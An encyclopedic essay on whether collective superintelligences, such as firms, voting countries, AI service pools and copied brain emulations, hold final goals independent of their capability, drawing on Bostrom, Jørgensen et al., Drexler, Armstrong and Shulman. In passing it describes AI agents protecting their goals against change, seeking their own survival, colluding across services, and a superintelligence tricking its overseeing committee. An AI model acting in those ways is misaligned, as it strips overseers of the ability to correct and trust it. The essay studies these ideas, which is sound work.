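# Whether collective superintelligences have final goals independent of their capability

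## Collective superintelligence and the orthogonality thesis

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects, such as people or computer programs, whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Bostrom also formulated the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence and its final goals can vary independently, so a very capable system might pursue almost anything. He framed the thesis for individual artificial agents. Whether it also holds for collectives is a separate question, because voting, pay and the other arrangements that make a group effective may also determine what the group pursues.

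### Three forms of superintelligence

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his distinction between speed, collective and quality superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as other animals cannot do much of what humans do. A collective superintelligence gets its power from the number and arrangement of its members, and it does best on tasks they can divide and work on in parallel.

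Companies illustrate the differences between types of superintelligence. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* points out that a company can design every part of a smartphone, which no single person could do. But a company lacks speed superintelligence, because no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute. Einstein invented general relativity, but ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to do so.

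A collective can become more capable by taking on more or better members, or by organising its members better. *SRG 4*, another guide from the same reading group, lists organisational improvements such as better communication channels, well-aligned incentives, the removal of bureaucratic failures and mechanisms for pooling information. Bostrom has elsewhere given examples from science, including anonymous peer review and the norm against personal attacks in argument. Such progress is slow. In a passage that appears in Pollock's notes on *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimates that humanity's total capacity improves by perhaps a couple of percent a year, and adds that organisations need constant reform just to avoid getting worse.

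Bostrom requires a collective superintelligence to vastly outperform every cognitive system of the early twenty-first century, including collective ones. No firm, market or government of today can qualify, nor can present-day humanity as a whole. The standard is relative, and he grants that humanity now might count as approaching superintelligence by the measure of the Pleistocene. Anyone studying collective superintelligence therefore has to reason from weaker collectives.

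Collectives also differ in how closely their members work together. In organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s* *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether the internet could become more than the backbone of a "loosely integrated collective superintelligence" and house a single unified intellect. Integration affects which problems a collective can solve. Some problems have many interdependent parts and no intermediate steps that can be checked separately, so members cannot divide the work among themselves. According to the extracts that Pollock reproduces, a loosely integrated collective might fail at these problems where a quality superintelligence would succeed, unless it first raised its own intelligence. Bostrom tentatively includes some strategic thinking and some scientific breakthroughs among them. A fully integrated collective is one mind, so the question about its goals is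 the familiar one about a single agent. The distinctive difficulties arise in looser collectives because their members keep their own aims.

Greater collective intelligence does not guarantee wisdom, which Bostrom describes as the ability to get the important things approximately right. He imagines an organisation with a very large staff of efficiently coordinated knowledge workers, who together can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology. It might still neglect precautions against existential risks, grow explosively for a short time and then collapse. The example illustrates how a capable organisation can lack good judgement, but it does not show that goals are independent of capability, because an organisation can ruin itself while pursuing an ordinary aim.

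### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) is that almost any final goal could in principle be combined with almost any level of intelligence. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, with possible agents at almost any point.

Intelligence here means roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, which includes skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. It does not imply kindness or sound values. Capability is slightly broader and refers to how well a system achieves goals across many tasks, whatever those goals are. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* describes it as the ultimate objective at which an agent aims. An instrumental goal is one pursued as a means to something else. If a machine's final goal is to maximise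 the number of paperclips, acquiring steel is an instrumental goal, which the machine will drop if it finds a better material.

The distinction matters because Bostrom expects instrumental goals to converge. Agents with very different final goals will often seek some of the same things, such as their own survival, because these are useful for almost any purpose. Two firms that both hoard cash may therefore have different final goals, and similar conduct is weak evidence that capable systems share a final goal.

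The phrase "more or less" in Bostrom's thesis allows for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also notes that an agent may only "have" a set of motivations if they play a working part in its decisions. If so, a company whose charter states one purpose but whose budgets and promotions serve another does not have the chartered purpose as its goal.

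"In principle" restricts the thesis to logical possibility. Bostrom says explicitly that the thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice, even for people who know how to build the intelligence. It also does not imply how likely different combinations of intelligence and final goals are to come about.

### Why a collective is a harder case

The idea behind the orthogonality thesis can be expressed with a simple model of a single agent. Let *A* be the set of actions open to the agent, *o*(*a*) the outcome it predicts from action *a*, and *U* a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number according to how far it fulfils the agent's goal. The agent searches *A* for the action that maximises *U*(*o*(*a*)). Neither the predictions nor the search procedure depends on what *U* rewards, so if a different function *V* replaces *U*, the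 same planner will pursue the new goal with the same skill. Goal and capability are separate parts in this model, though real agents may not divide so neatly.

A collective need not have such a *U*. It has members with utility functions *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, and arrangements, such as a voting procedure or a pay scheme, that turn their wishes, judgments and actions into joint behaviour. That behaviour may fit the pursuit of some goal *U*, but *U* is then a product of the members and the arrangements together, so no one can replace it without changing the members or the arrangements.

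Suppose a manufacturer starts measuring each department's sales every day and pays bonuses based on the figures. Staff who used to work against each other now coordinate, and the firm gets better at carrying out its plans. It may also start to sacrifice product durability for sales, although nobody decided that durability mattered less. The same organisational change would then have altered both what the firm can do and what it pursues.

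Bostrom's own account contains the same overlap. He lists well-aligned incentives among the things that make networks and organisations more capable, but incentives also steer what members do, by rewarding some actions and penalising others. In another extract in Pollock's notes, Bostrom attributes many of the inefficiencies of human groups to the near impossibility of all members fully sharing a purpose. A "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid those coordination problems, so its agreement about the goal would make it more capable.

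The economist Glen Weyl, of Microsoft Research, ties the two together even more closely. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025) reports a talk in which he urged his audience to picture superintelligence as a collective, self-regulating system of living things and their environment, on the model of James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis. He argued that digital systems cut off from people are dangerous because they lack the feedback that would keep them in balance, and of little use because they have no place in production. If he is right, the same ties to people make a system useful and keep its conduct within bounds. But this is a claim about how engineers should build AI systems, and the orthogonality thesis could still hold because a badly behaved collective might be possible even if it were hard to make useful.

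Some improvements, such as faster computers for every member or a quicker messaging system, need not change what any member wants. But a quicker messaging system may still change the collective's goal by giving more influence to the members who use it most. The dependence between goal and capability must therefore be assessed separately for each mechanism.

### Existence, possibility and stability

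The question of whether a collective's goals are independent of its capability contains three separate questions. This division is an addition to Bostrom's account.

One question is whether a collective has a final goal at all. Shoppers in a street have goals, and their movements produce joint behaviour, but it does not follow that the crowd has a goal. Philosophers disagree about what test a collective must pass to be credited with one. If a collective has no final goal, the question of whether that goal is independent of its capability does not arise.

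Another claim, about possibility, extends Bostrom's thesis to groups. It holds that for more or less any goal and any level of capability, some possible collective has both. One example for each pairing would establish this, even if the examples were contrived and no one was likely to build them.

The stability claim is that a given collective keeps the same goal as its capability grows. For single agents, Bostrom gives a reason to expect something like this, which he calls goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to fulfil its present goals if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them. He allows exceptions. For instance, an agent might adopt keeping promises as a final goal so that others will trust it in a bargain. The argument has a further gap when applied to a collective, because someone able to protect the group's goal must be motivated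 to do so, and each member may care more about something else.

Either the possibility claim or the stability claim can be true without the other. If a charity of any size could in principle have any purpose, but every actual charity began to care mostly about its own budget once it grew past a thousand staff, the possibility claim would be true and the stability claim false. If every possible collective sought only growth from its founding to its end, the stability claim would be true and the possibility claim false.

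The claim that a collective's final goals are stable also requires a way to tell whether it is still the same collective. Bostrom observes that advanced software agents might copy themselves, swap memories and rebuild their own minds, so that a population of them would resemble a "functional soup" more than a society of separate persons. He suggests that, for some purposes, it might be better to distinguish the processes in it by their final values. But if a collective is identified by its goal, it keeps that goal by definition. The stability claim has content only if the collective is tracked over time by something else, such as its legal identity or an unbroken succession of members.

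### Whether corporations count as superintelligences

Firms are the most familiar example of a capable collective that might have its own goal. *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* describes a popular view that corporations are already superintelligent agents, because they outperform individuals on a range of cognitive tasks and seek profit or shareholder value, which differs from humanity's overall goals. *The UFAI among us* likewise treats corporations as artificial intelligences made up of people, and says their values may differ from those people's values. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* argues that economists routinely model organisations as having preferences, and that organisations have a lot of power to achieve what they prefer. It also reports an objection from the AI-risk researcher Luke Muehlhauser, who thought organisations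 were less versatile than humans.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, developed the fullest case against the view in his writing on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. In *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, he concedes that corporations far outperform individuals on work that splits up well, such as designing an airliner, but says they do little better than their best member on other work. A company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010 could have picked its strongest player but would probably not have played far above that player's level. Garry Kasparov similarly won his chess game against "the World", a large crowd of opponents. Yudkowsky argues that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design.

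Yudkowsky's stricter test, from Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, is instrumental efficiency. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to an observer if its strategy always does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy the observer can think of. Corporations fail this test by any reasonable account of what they want. A company's share price often jumps when it dismisses its chief executive, because many investors had known for years that something was wrong but had no way to profit from correcting it. Yudkowsky adds that if firms were efficient, a customer could get the best nuclear plant humans can imagine just by writing a good enough contract.

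Yudkowsky also doubts that firms pursue their supposed goals very consistently. An executive may pass up a profit for fear of personal prosecution. Directors and employees will not do everything possible to ensure the firm's survival, or to preserve a utility function that he thinks is not represented anywhere in the firm. Corporations therefore do not meet the conditions of the theorems under which they would be consistent maximisers of anything, he argues, and neither do individual humans.

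A commenter on the efficiency article accepts that a corporation may fall short of Bostrom's definition but doesn't think this matters much. The commenter argues that being smarter than humans in every way is sufficient to raise most of the interesting problems about AI, but necessary for almost none of them, and that an "idealized corporation" is a better starting point for thinking about AI than an idealized human. The counterargument is that efficiency is a plausible result of enough cognitive power and separates the superintelligences that matter from much weaker things such as corporations.

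Yudkowsky is right about the classification, and Bostrom's relative threshold would exclude today's firms even if they were far better run. The reply is stronger on the question about goals, because the orthogonality thesis covers more or less any level of intelligence, including the modest level of a firm. A firm that grew more capable and came to pursue a different goal would be a counterexample to the stability claim, and researchers might be able to tell from its records whether a new pay scheme or a change of members was responsible.

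Firms are a poorer guide to the range of goals that collectives could have. Even tobacco companies, as Yudkowsky notes, consist entirely of humans who might object to being turned into paperclips, and their managers personally face pressure from rivals, governments and public opinion. If no existing company has a monstrous final goal, its staff and these outside pressures may be the reason, whereas a collective of artificial agents could have no members who would object to such a goal.

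## How to tell whether a collective has a goal

People often speak of groups as single agents, saying that a country wants something its neighbour opposes or that a company has a new strategy. Such statements simplify, but they help people predict what the country or company will do. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a test based on this predictive value. Under the test, a group is an agent if treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal successfully predicts its behaviour. The group needs no leader, and its members need not share an objective. A jazz ensemble, a school of fish, or a market whose buyers and sellers want different things might pass.

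### A test of prediction

The test compares two models. In the detailed model, every member is a separate decision-maker with its own utility function. In the simpler model, a single decision-maker with one utility function replaces them all. Both models separate particular events, such as a vote, from the standing policies and conditions behind them, such as the tax on fuel or a citizen's way of deciding. An intervention changes one of those policies or conditions from outside.

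A model that merely repeated past decisions could predict undisturbed behaviour without any reference to goals. The simpler model must therefore also be right about what happens after interventions. Let *L* be the detailed model and *H* the simpler one. Let *τ* translate outcomes in *L* into the terms of *H*, and let *ω* do the same for interventions. Then *H* is a valid abstraction of *L* if, for every intervention *y* that *ω* covers,

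P_L(*τ*(outcome) | *y*) = P_H(outcome | *ω*(*y*)).

Suppose an analyst treats a country as an agent that weighs industrial output against clean air, and a fuel tax leads a thousand citizens to vote differently. The analyst should be able to translate the tax into a change in the country's preferences, work out what a rational agent with those preferences would do, and get the same pollution level that the actual vote produces.

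"Rational" here usually means that a decision-maker's policy is a best response to everyone else's policies, whatever they are. A best response maximises the expected value of the decision-maker's utility function given those policies. Jørgensen and colleagues allow other standards of rationality, and the choice of standard can change whether a collective counts as having a goal. In one example, two agents share a utility function and each chooses 0 or 1. The payoff is 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. A single agent in control of both choices would always pick 1 twice. Two separate agents may settle on 0 twice, because either would lose by switching alone, so the pair fails the test even though its members want the same thing. The pair passes if each agent chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt. A goal that all members share is therefore not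 automatically a goal of the collective, because the members also need some way to coordinate.

### The actor and the critic

A collective can also have a goal that none of its members has. One example is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, which trains programs by reward. The actor chooses an action, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction. The critic's utility depends only on accuracy, and falls as the squared difference between predicted and actual reward grows. Neither part has the reward itself as its objective, since the actor would do just as well if a high prediction were false, and the critic would do just as well if it correctly predicted a low reward.

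In the simplest version, the action leads to one of two states, each with its own probability of producing a reward. Suppose that probability is 0.2 in the first state and 0.8 in the second, and that action A leads to the second state 30% of the time and action B 60% of the time. An accurate critic predicts 0.38 for A (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) and 0.56 for B, so the actor picks B. If an engineer then swaps the two states' reward probabilities, the predictions become 0.62 for A and 0.44 for B, and the actor switches to A. Both times the system takes the action with the higher expected reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for every setting of the probabilities, so a model with one reward-maximising agent is a valid abstraction of the two-part system.

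The proof resolves the puzzle of why the system as a whole seems to have an incentive to influence the state when a standard graphical method for finding incentives implies that neither the actor nor the critic has one. Zachary Kenton and colleagues had proposed the one-agent model in 2023 as a possible alternative description, but not argued for it.

The proof assumes that the critic predicts perfectly. If the critic consistently overrated action A, the actor would keep choosing A and the system would no longer maximise reward. In this example, the evidence for the goal depends on the system's capability, because a better critic makes the system more capable and also produces the match between behaviour and reward that justifies ascribing the goal. An observer could describe a system with a poor critic as pursuing reward badly, or as successfully pursuing whatever the critic overrates.

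### Trivial goals and fixed members

A utility function that gives every outcome the same value fits any behaviour, because every action maximises it. Even a stone counts as a rational agent that pursues it. Such a description makes no false predictions because it rules out no behaviour. This is an extreme case of a familiar problem in inferring goals from behaviour, which is that many utility functions usually fit the same choices.

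Jørgensen and colleagues respond with a non-triviality condition. An agent is non-trivial only if there are at least two sets of surrounding conditions in which it would respond differently to the same immediate information. The actor-critic system, unlike a stone, meets this condition because it changes its action when the rewards change. But the condition constrains only behaviour, not the utility function, so a system that changed its behaviour haphazardly would still satisfy the formal definition with a constant utility function. The analyst therefore also has to ask whether the proposed goal rules out any behaviour.

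Even an informative utility function may not be the only one that fits a collective's conduct. Two functions can rank the options identically in every choice the collective has faced so far, yet differently in choices that only a more capable collective would face. Finding a function that fits a firm's present conduct therefore doesn't show whether the firm will keep its goal as it grows.

According to Proposition 16 in the paper, a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if none of its members is one, meaning that each member's policy stays the same whatever changes elsewhere in the system. This holds under two conditions. Every intervention in the simpler model must correspond to a possible intervention in the detailed one. The simpler model must also represent separately the different situations in which the group acts, since otherwise a change in how often each situation occurs could look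 like a change of policy.

The proof compares any two sets of surrounding conditions in the simpler model, each of which an intervention on the detailed model can produce. The members' policies are the same in both cases, so the group responds to the same information in the same way. The simpler model must match that behaviour, so its single decision-maker never changes how it responds to the same information and fails the non-triviality condition.

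Members that adapt need not form a collective agent, as the two agents stuck on 0 illustrate. A fixed policy may also be very skilful. A chess program with frozen code responds to each position and may beat every human, but it would keep playing to win if the tournament started to reward losing, so it would not count as a non-trivial agent. Proposition 16 can therefore rule out this kind of agency in a group of such programs, but it does not show that the group is harmless.

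### Voters as a single agent

Jørgensen and colleagues tried the test on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and each citizen has a utility function of the form

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²,

where *q* is the pollution of the citizen's own country and *Q* is the total for all five. The numbers *a*, *b* and *d* vary between citizens. The first term is the benefit of pollution to the citizen, the second makes that benefit level off, and the third is the harm from the total. The interventions lower citizens' values of *a*, as a tax or an advocacy campaign might.

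The simpler model treats each country as one agent with utility *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*². Maximising this gives *q* = *A*/2*B* − (*D*/*B*)*Q*, so only the ratios *A*/*B* and *D*/*B* affect what a country does. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 random interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences. They tested its predictions on 500 further interventions against a baseline that predicted no change in pollution.

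They ran the simulation under three voting rules. In Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report their preferences, and payments give them an incentive to report honestly. The country chooses the pollution level that maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities. Under median voting, the country adopts the middle vote. Under random dictator, a lottery picks one citizen in each country, whose utility function determines the country's choice. The errors below are average errors in predicted pollution, summed across the five countries.

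| Voting rule | Error of single-agent model | Error of baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The VCG result was predictable because the sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as each citizen's utility, with *A* equal to the sum of the *a*s and so on. A country under VCG is therefore the kind of agent that the model assumes, and the remaining error comes from the network's imperfect learning. The median voting result is more informative because a good fit was not guaranteed. A different citizen may cast the middle vote when other countries pollute more, yet a single utility function for each country still predicted its choices well.

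The network failed under random dictator, although in any one draw each country follows a coherent goal, that of the selected citizen. The researchers did supply the average of the citizens' own values for *D*/*B*, but the network was not told who had won the lottery, and a single fixed utility function cannot represent a goal that changes with every draw. A country that holds a new lottery for each decision has no lasting goal to discover, whereas if it held only one lottery, an observer who knew the winner could predict its later choices.

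The simulation is a proof of concept, and Jørgensen and colleagues chose simplicity over realism. They assume that a country's utility function has the same form as its citizens'. The model could therefore fit a consistent country poorly if its voting rule led it to pursue a goal of a different form. The assumption probably helps with median voting, since the median voter is a citizen with a utility function of exactly that form. They also assume that interventions change only *A*/*B*, not *D*/*B*, which they know to be true only for VCG.

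The models also describe an equilibrium, in which everyone has finished adjusting to everyone else, so they do not cover how members learn to act together. A utility function that predicts pollution does not show whether a country wants industrial output for its own sake or as a means to something else. And because no country in the simulation becomes more capable, the results bear on whether a goal exists but do not test the stability claim.

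### Beliefs and motives inside the group

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit consider a group's internal states as well as its behaviour. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) describes three conditions from their 2011 book that they regard as necessary and jointly sufficient for agency. An agent must have representational states, such as beliefs, and motivational states, such as desires or preferences. It must also have a capacity to process these states and act on them. List and Pettit argue that companies, trade unions, governments, political parties, churches and universities can meet all three conditions.

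On this functional account, a state counts as a belief or a desire because of what it does. An airline's demand forecast can serve as a belief, and its profit target as a desire, if its managers use them to set the timetable. The members need not share the belief or the desire. List and Pettit also prove an impossibility theorem that restricts how a group can form consistent judgments from those of its members. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List extends the comparison to software, treating organisations and AI systems as two kinds of non-human, goal-directed agent.

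The behavioural and functional accounts can give different results. A school of fish passes the behavioural test if a one-agent model predicts how it will swerve, but it meets List and Pettit's functional conditions only if something in the school works as its belief about the predator. A company with forecasts, targets and a working executive committee may meet those conditions even if its decisions are too erratic for any simple utility function to predict.

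Separating beliefs from motives makes it easier to tell a change of goal from a gain in knowledge. The best-response standard does not allow for mistaken beliefs, because it requires the decision-maker to respond correctly to actual conditions. A fishing cooperative might want a large catch for decades but overfish because it wrongly believes that stocks are healthy. By the best-response standard, it is not pursuing a long-term catch, and quick profit fits its conduct better. If better surveys later lead it to fish less, it will appear to have gained a new goal, whereas on List and Pettit's account it had the same goal throughout and corrected a belief.

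A looser standard of rationality would reduce the problem. Jørgensen and colleagues note that their framework can allow for policies that are only approximately optimal, and with a loose enough standard we could identify the cooperative's original aim. But the looser the standard, the more utility functions fit the same behaviour.

List and Pettit's conditions are harder to check, because an organisation's official forecasts and targets may have little effect on what it does. Members may also vote strategically on the group's judgments. The official view is then partly a result of manoeuvring, and knowledge of the individual members may be a better guide to what the group does next. Showing that a firm kept its goal through a large increase in capability requires evidence from both its behaviour and its internal records. Experiments or natural changes in the firm's circumstances can reveal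 how its behaviour responds, and internal records can help show whether a change in behaviour came from new information or new aims.

### Capability without a system-wide goal

A very capable collective might have no goal by either standard. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that superintelligent AI could take this form, which he calls comprehensive AI services. He describes a large pool of AI systems, each performing limited tasks such as translating a text, designing a component or criticising a design. Some services coordinate others, and some develop new ones. The pool could eventually cover almost any task people want done, including AI research, without any single agent that could do everything.

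Translation is one of Drexler's main examples. A translation system takes in a text and returns a translation, which completes the task. Excellent translation may require wide knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but that knowledge does not give the system a further objective in the world. Drexler adds that strong optimisation for a limited task tends to remove abilities the task doesn't need, because they use resources, just as a racing car has no room for a busload of passengers.

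Drexler's argument also has to cover the pool as a whole, since many people have assumed that a system of rational agents must itself behave as one. People usually expect rational agents to maximise utility because of a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's choices meet certain consistency conditions, it must choose as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Drexler points out that a system can meet these conditions trivially, by doing nothing, valuing all outcomes equally or acting only once. More importantly, each service may meet the conditions while the pool does not. There is no standard way to add up different agents' utilities, and game theory shows that rational agents may reach an outcome when another would have been better for some of them and worse for none. This lack of unity can be useful in a pool of services, for example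 when one service proposes plans and another looks for their faults.

Drexler also objects that treating the pool as one agent leaves out a client's option to talk to one service without talking to its competitor. The two descriptions are therefore not equivalent, but a simplified model may still be accurate for a narrower purpose. An abstraction in the sense of Jørgensen and colleagues has to match the detailed model only for the interventions that its translation covers. A one-agent model of a country can predict the effect of a fuel tax even though lobbyists can approach citizens one by one. A pool of services might likewise act as an agent in response to some changes and not others.

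Proposition 16 gives the services model some formal support. Drexler observes that services that are fixed functions cannot negotiate or adapt to one another's purposes, and under the proposition's conditions a pool of only such services cannot be a non-trivial agent. But his model also includes services that monitor and upgrade the others. If these belong to the collective, some of its policies respond to circumstances, and the proposition no longer applies. The collective might then pursue whatever the upgrades select for, such as user approval or revenue.

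Drexler accepts that such a system would drift in certain directions. Useful services stay in operation and attract more resources, so the system tends towards self-preservation and growth even if no part of it plans for either. He calls these tendencies tropisms and finds them in today's global economy. He thinks that, like the tendencies of an ecosystem, they do not amount to a will. The behavioural test makes this partly an empirical question. If a regulator closed off one source of computing power, a single agent with the goal of growth would look for the best substitute available to the whole system. If the separate services instead responded in a way that a one-agent model could not predict, the tendency would be only a tropism.

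A capable system with no final goal does not refute the orthogonality thesis, because it has no goal to pair with its intelligence. Drexler uses the thesis as a premise. It implies that even a superintelligent system could have a bounded goal, such as translating a sentence, which gives it no reason to seek power. He objects to the further assumption that highly intelligent systems must be agents with open-ended goals.

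Counting complete indifference as the pool's goal would not support the orthogonality thesis. Indifference is the constant utility function, which fits every system, so attributing it to the pool would not show that great capability can be combined with an unusual goal.

The pool of services would threaten the possibility claim only if collectives could not become superintelligent any other way, because then no superintelligent collective would have a final goal. Drexler does not claim this. He says that people could combine services into complex agents, including a unified general AI, and he considers the unintended emergence of agent-like behaviour a real concern. Comprehensive AI services therefore fall outside the orthogonality thesis, though they do show that a collective's capability does not establish that it has a final goal.

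Later changes in AI make unintended emergence harder to dismiss. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that the 2019 report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The report had given the impression, perhaps unintentionally, that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* extends the services model to large language models and still presents general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. But Drexler had argued that collusion between services is easy to prevent partly because they would differ in their histories, knowledge and objectives. Services built on the same foundation model share much of their history and knowledge. A pool of them might begin without a final goal and acquire one as they became better at working together. The stability claim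 does not cover that change, because it applies only to collectives that already have a goal.

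## Whether any goal can be combined with any level of collective capability

The possibility claim requires at least one possible collective, however contrived, for each combination of goal and capability level. Defending it therefore requires a general method for building a capable collective around any goal, and existing arguments about single agents provide most of that method.

### Armstrong's argument for single agents

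Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends the orthogonality thesis for single agents in detail. Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is simple enough to use and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He concentrates on high intelligence because it is always possible to make a capable agent less capable.

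Armstrong's argument begins with AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses whichever actions bring the most reward. The reward can be based on any measurable goal, and the same method works whichever goal is used. Because no computer could run AIXI, Armstrong imagines giving a similar agent, which also could not exist, the job of designing a machine that could exist in our universe and would pursue some goal *G* as effectively as possible. If the agent would succeed, such a machine is possible.

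Armstrong argues from how much a sceptic would have to deny, which does not prove that the designer in the thought experiment would succeed. The sceptic must say that for some *G*, no training or evolution could produce an efficient machine with that goal, and that a human society could not build one even with a million years and huge resources. It would also follow, he says, that a rich society that badly wanted to achieve *G* could not. He thinks this goes against everything we know about human nature.

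The example of the society supports the possibility claim only if its people want *G* for its own sake. If they pursued *G* because a powerful being had threatened to destroy them if they didn't, *G* would be an instrumental goal and survival would be their final goal.

### Members that share a goal

An argument for collectives can start from Armstrong's conclusion. It has four premises:

1. For more or less any goal *G*, there could be an agent of at least modest capability with *G* as its final goal.
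2. There could be many such agents, all with the same *G*.
3. These agents could divide the work of achieving *G* among themselves without giving the goal up.
4. Adding members or improving their organisation could raise the collective's capability to any level that collectives can reach, without changing *G*.

Armstrong comes close to this argument in a footnote. Some people believe that all AIs above a certain level of intelligence must end up with the same motives. Armstrong suggests that they consider a society of AIs below that level, linked closely enough to form a "superorganism". The superorganism could have any particular goal and still be highly intelligent. Even if it discovered whatever moral truth is supposed to change the minds of more intelligent AIs, the discovery would not change what its members want, because by assumption they are not intelligent enough for that to happen.

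A simple model shows why a shared goal helps. Let each of *n* members choose an action *a*ᵢ, let *o*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) be the outcome, and give every member the same utility function *U*. The collective looks for the joint plan that maximises *U*(*o*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ)). Once it has such a plan, no member can gain by deviating, because anything that raised one member's utility would raise *U* above its maximum. Adding a member cannot lower the best available result if the newcomer can stay idle without making the others worse off. All of this remains true if the members share a different function *V* instead, so goal and capability are as separate in this model as in the model of a single agent.

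Finding the best joint plan may be very hard. Twenty members with ten possible actions each have 10²⁰ joint plans to consider. Two agents with the same utility function can also get stuck on the worse of two outcomes, as in the example from Jørgensen and colleagues. The members therefore need some organisation, such as a coordinator who chooses a plan and sends it to the rest. Even a well-organised collective may fail at problems that its members cannot divide. These difficulties limit how capable a collective can become, but they apply equally to every *G* that does not interfere with the organisation.

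In another of Armstrong's constructions, only one member needs to hold *G*. He imagines a human-level AI with goal *G* connected to an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. The human-level AI asks what each available decision would lead to and picks the one that best achieves *G*, so the pair is a superintelligent system with that goal. Armstrong concludes that anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must also deny that Oracles are possible. He also considers a committee of human-level AIs that supervises a superintelligence and checks its actions against *G*. This works only if the superintelligence cannot trick the committee. The problem does not arise if all the members want *G*, because none gains by misleading the others about how to achieve it.

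### Copies and superorganisms

Copies of one agent, such as Bostrom's "copy clan", are the simplest example of a collective whose members share a goal. But a digital copy of a human mind might not keep the original's goals. Bostrom warns that creating such a copy could corrupt its motives, as could later attempts to enhance it.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how a very large group of copied whole brain emulations might work. A whole brain emulation is software that reproduces the behaviour of a human brain closely enough to do a person's job. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

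That readiness makes the group more productive. It can save the state of a rested, focused emulation, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterward. Every task then gets a worker at its best, which Shulman thinks might multiply output severalfold. The group can also teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, build the next generation from those that perform best, and delete the rest.

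Deletion also protects the goal, because copies that have different experiences may come to want different things. Members of the superorganism therefore agree to be replaced after a limited time by fresh copies of the saved original, whose loyalties can be established beforehand through psychological tests and staged situations. Shulman concludes that any number of copies could have identical and stable motives. If so, the collective could become more capable by adding copies without changing its goal, and would be an example for the stability claim as well as the possibility claim.

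An emulation that cared above all about its own survival would not cooperate with this scheme. Shulman replies that many people have a broader idea of survival. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. Other emulations might accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of death. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future copies would have reason to make them care about one another, because a conflict between two copies it valued equally would be bad by its own standards.

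In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that the benefits of shared values outweigh the drawbacks. He notes that agents with identical values can still coordinate poorly, and that among successful organisations, small teams share values much more than nations do. Deleting copies could also lose useful skills, because copies that have adapted to different jobs may have no way to merge what they have learned, and the best all-round copy may be worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson thinks that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the same benefits with fewer drawbacks.

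Hanson's objections count against Shulman's prediction that superorganisms would dominate. They weaken the possibility claim much less, because it does not require the collective to be efficient. A group that deletes its experienced members can run more copies to make up for the loss, or keep written records for their replacements to read. But the objections do show that a collective gives up some capability when it preserves its goal by discarding experience.

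### Goals that interfere with cooperation

Exact copies do not always want the same outcome. If each copy wants to be as rich as possible, each wants the wealth to go to a different copy. A reader's comment on *Shulman On Superorgs* observes that emulations would gain little from all believing that the individual comes first, but that if they all put the superorganism's needs first, they could disagree about everything else. The members of the collective must therefore want the same state of the world. Making one particular person rich is a suitable goal because a thousand agents could all work toward it.

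Selfish copies could also belong to a collective with a different goal. Armstrong points out that employees do all sorts of work they do not care about because they need the money. He suggests that one algorithm could contain both an employee and a "corporation" that pays it, and that the whole could then have any goal the corporation can measure. Selfish members cooperate only under certain conditions, but the possibility claim is true if just one arrangement works.

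Members that value betrayal for its own sake would be poor recruits for almost any collective. This is consistent with the possibility claim, which requires only that each goal could belong to some capable collective, not that every set of members could form one. A capable collective could also have the goal of betraying outsiders, because its members could be loyal to one another while deceiving everyone else.

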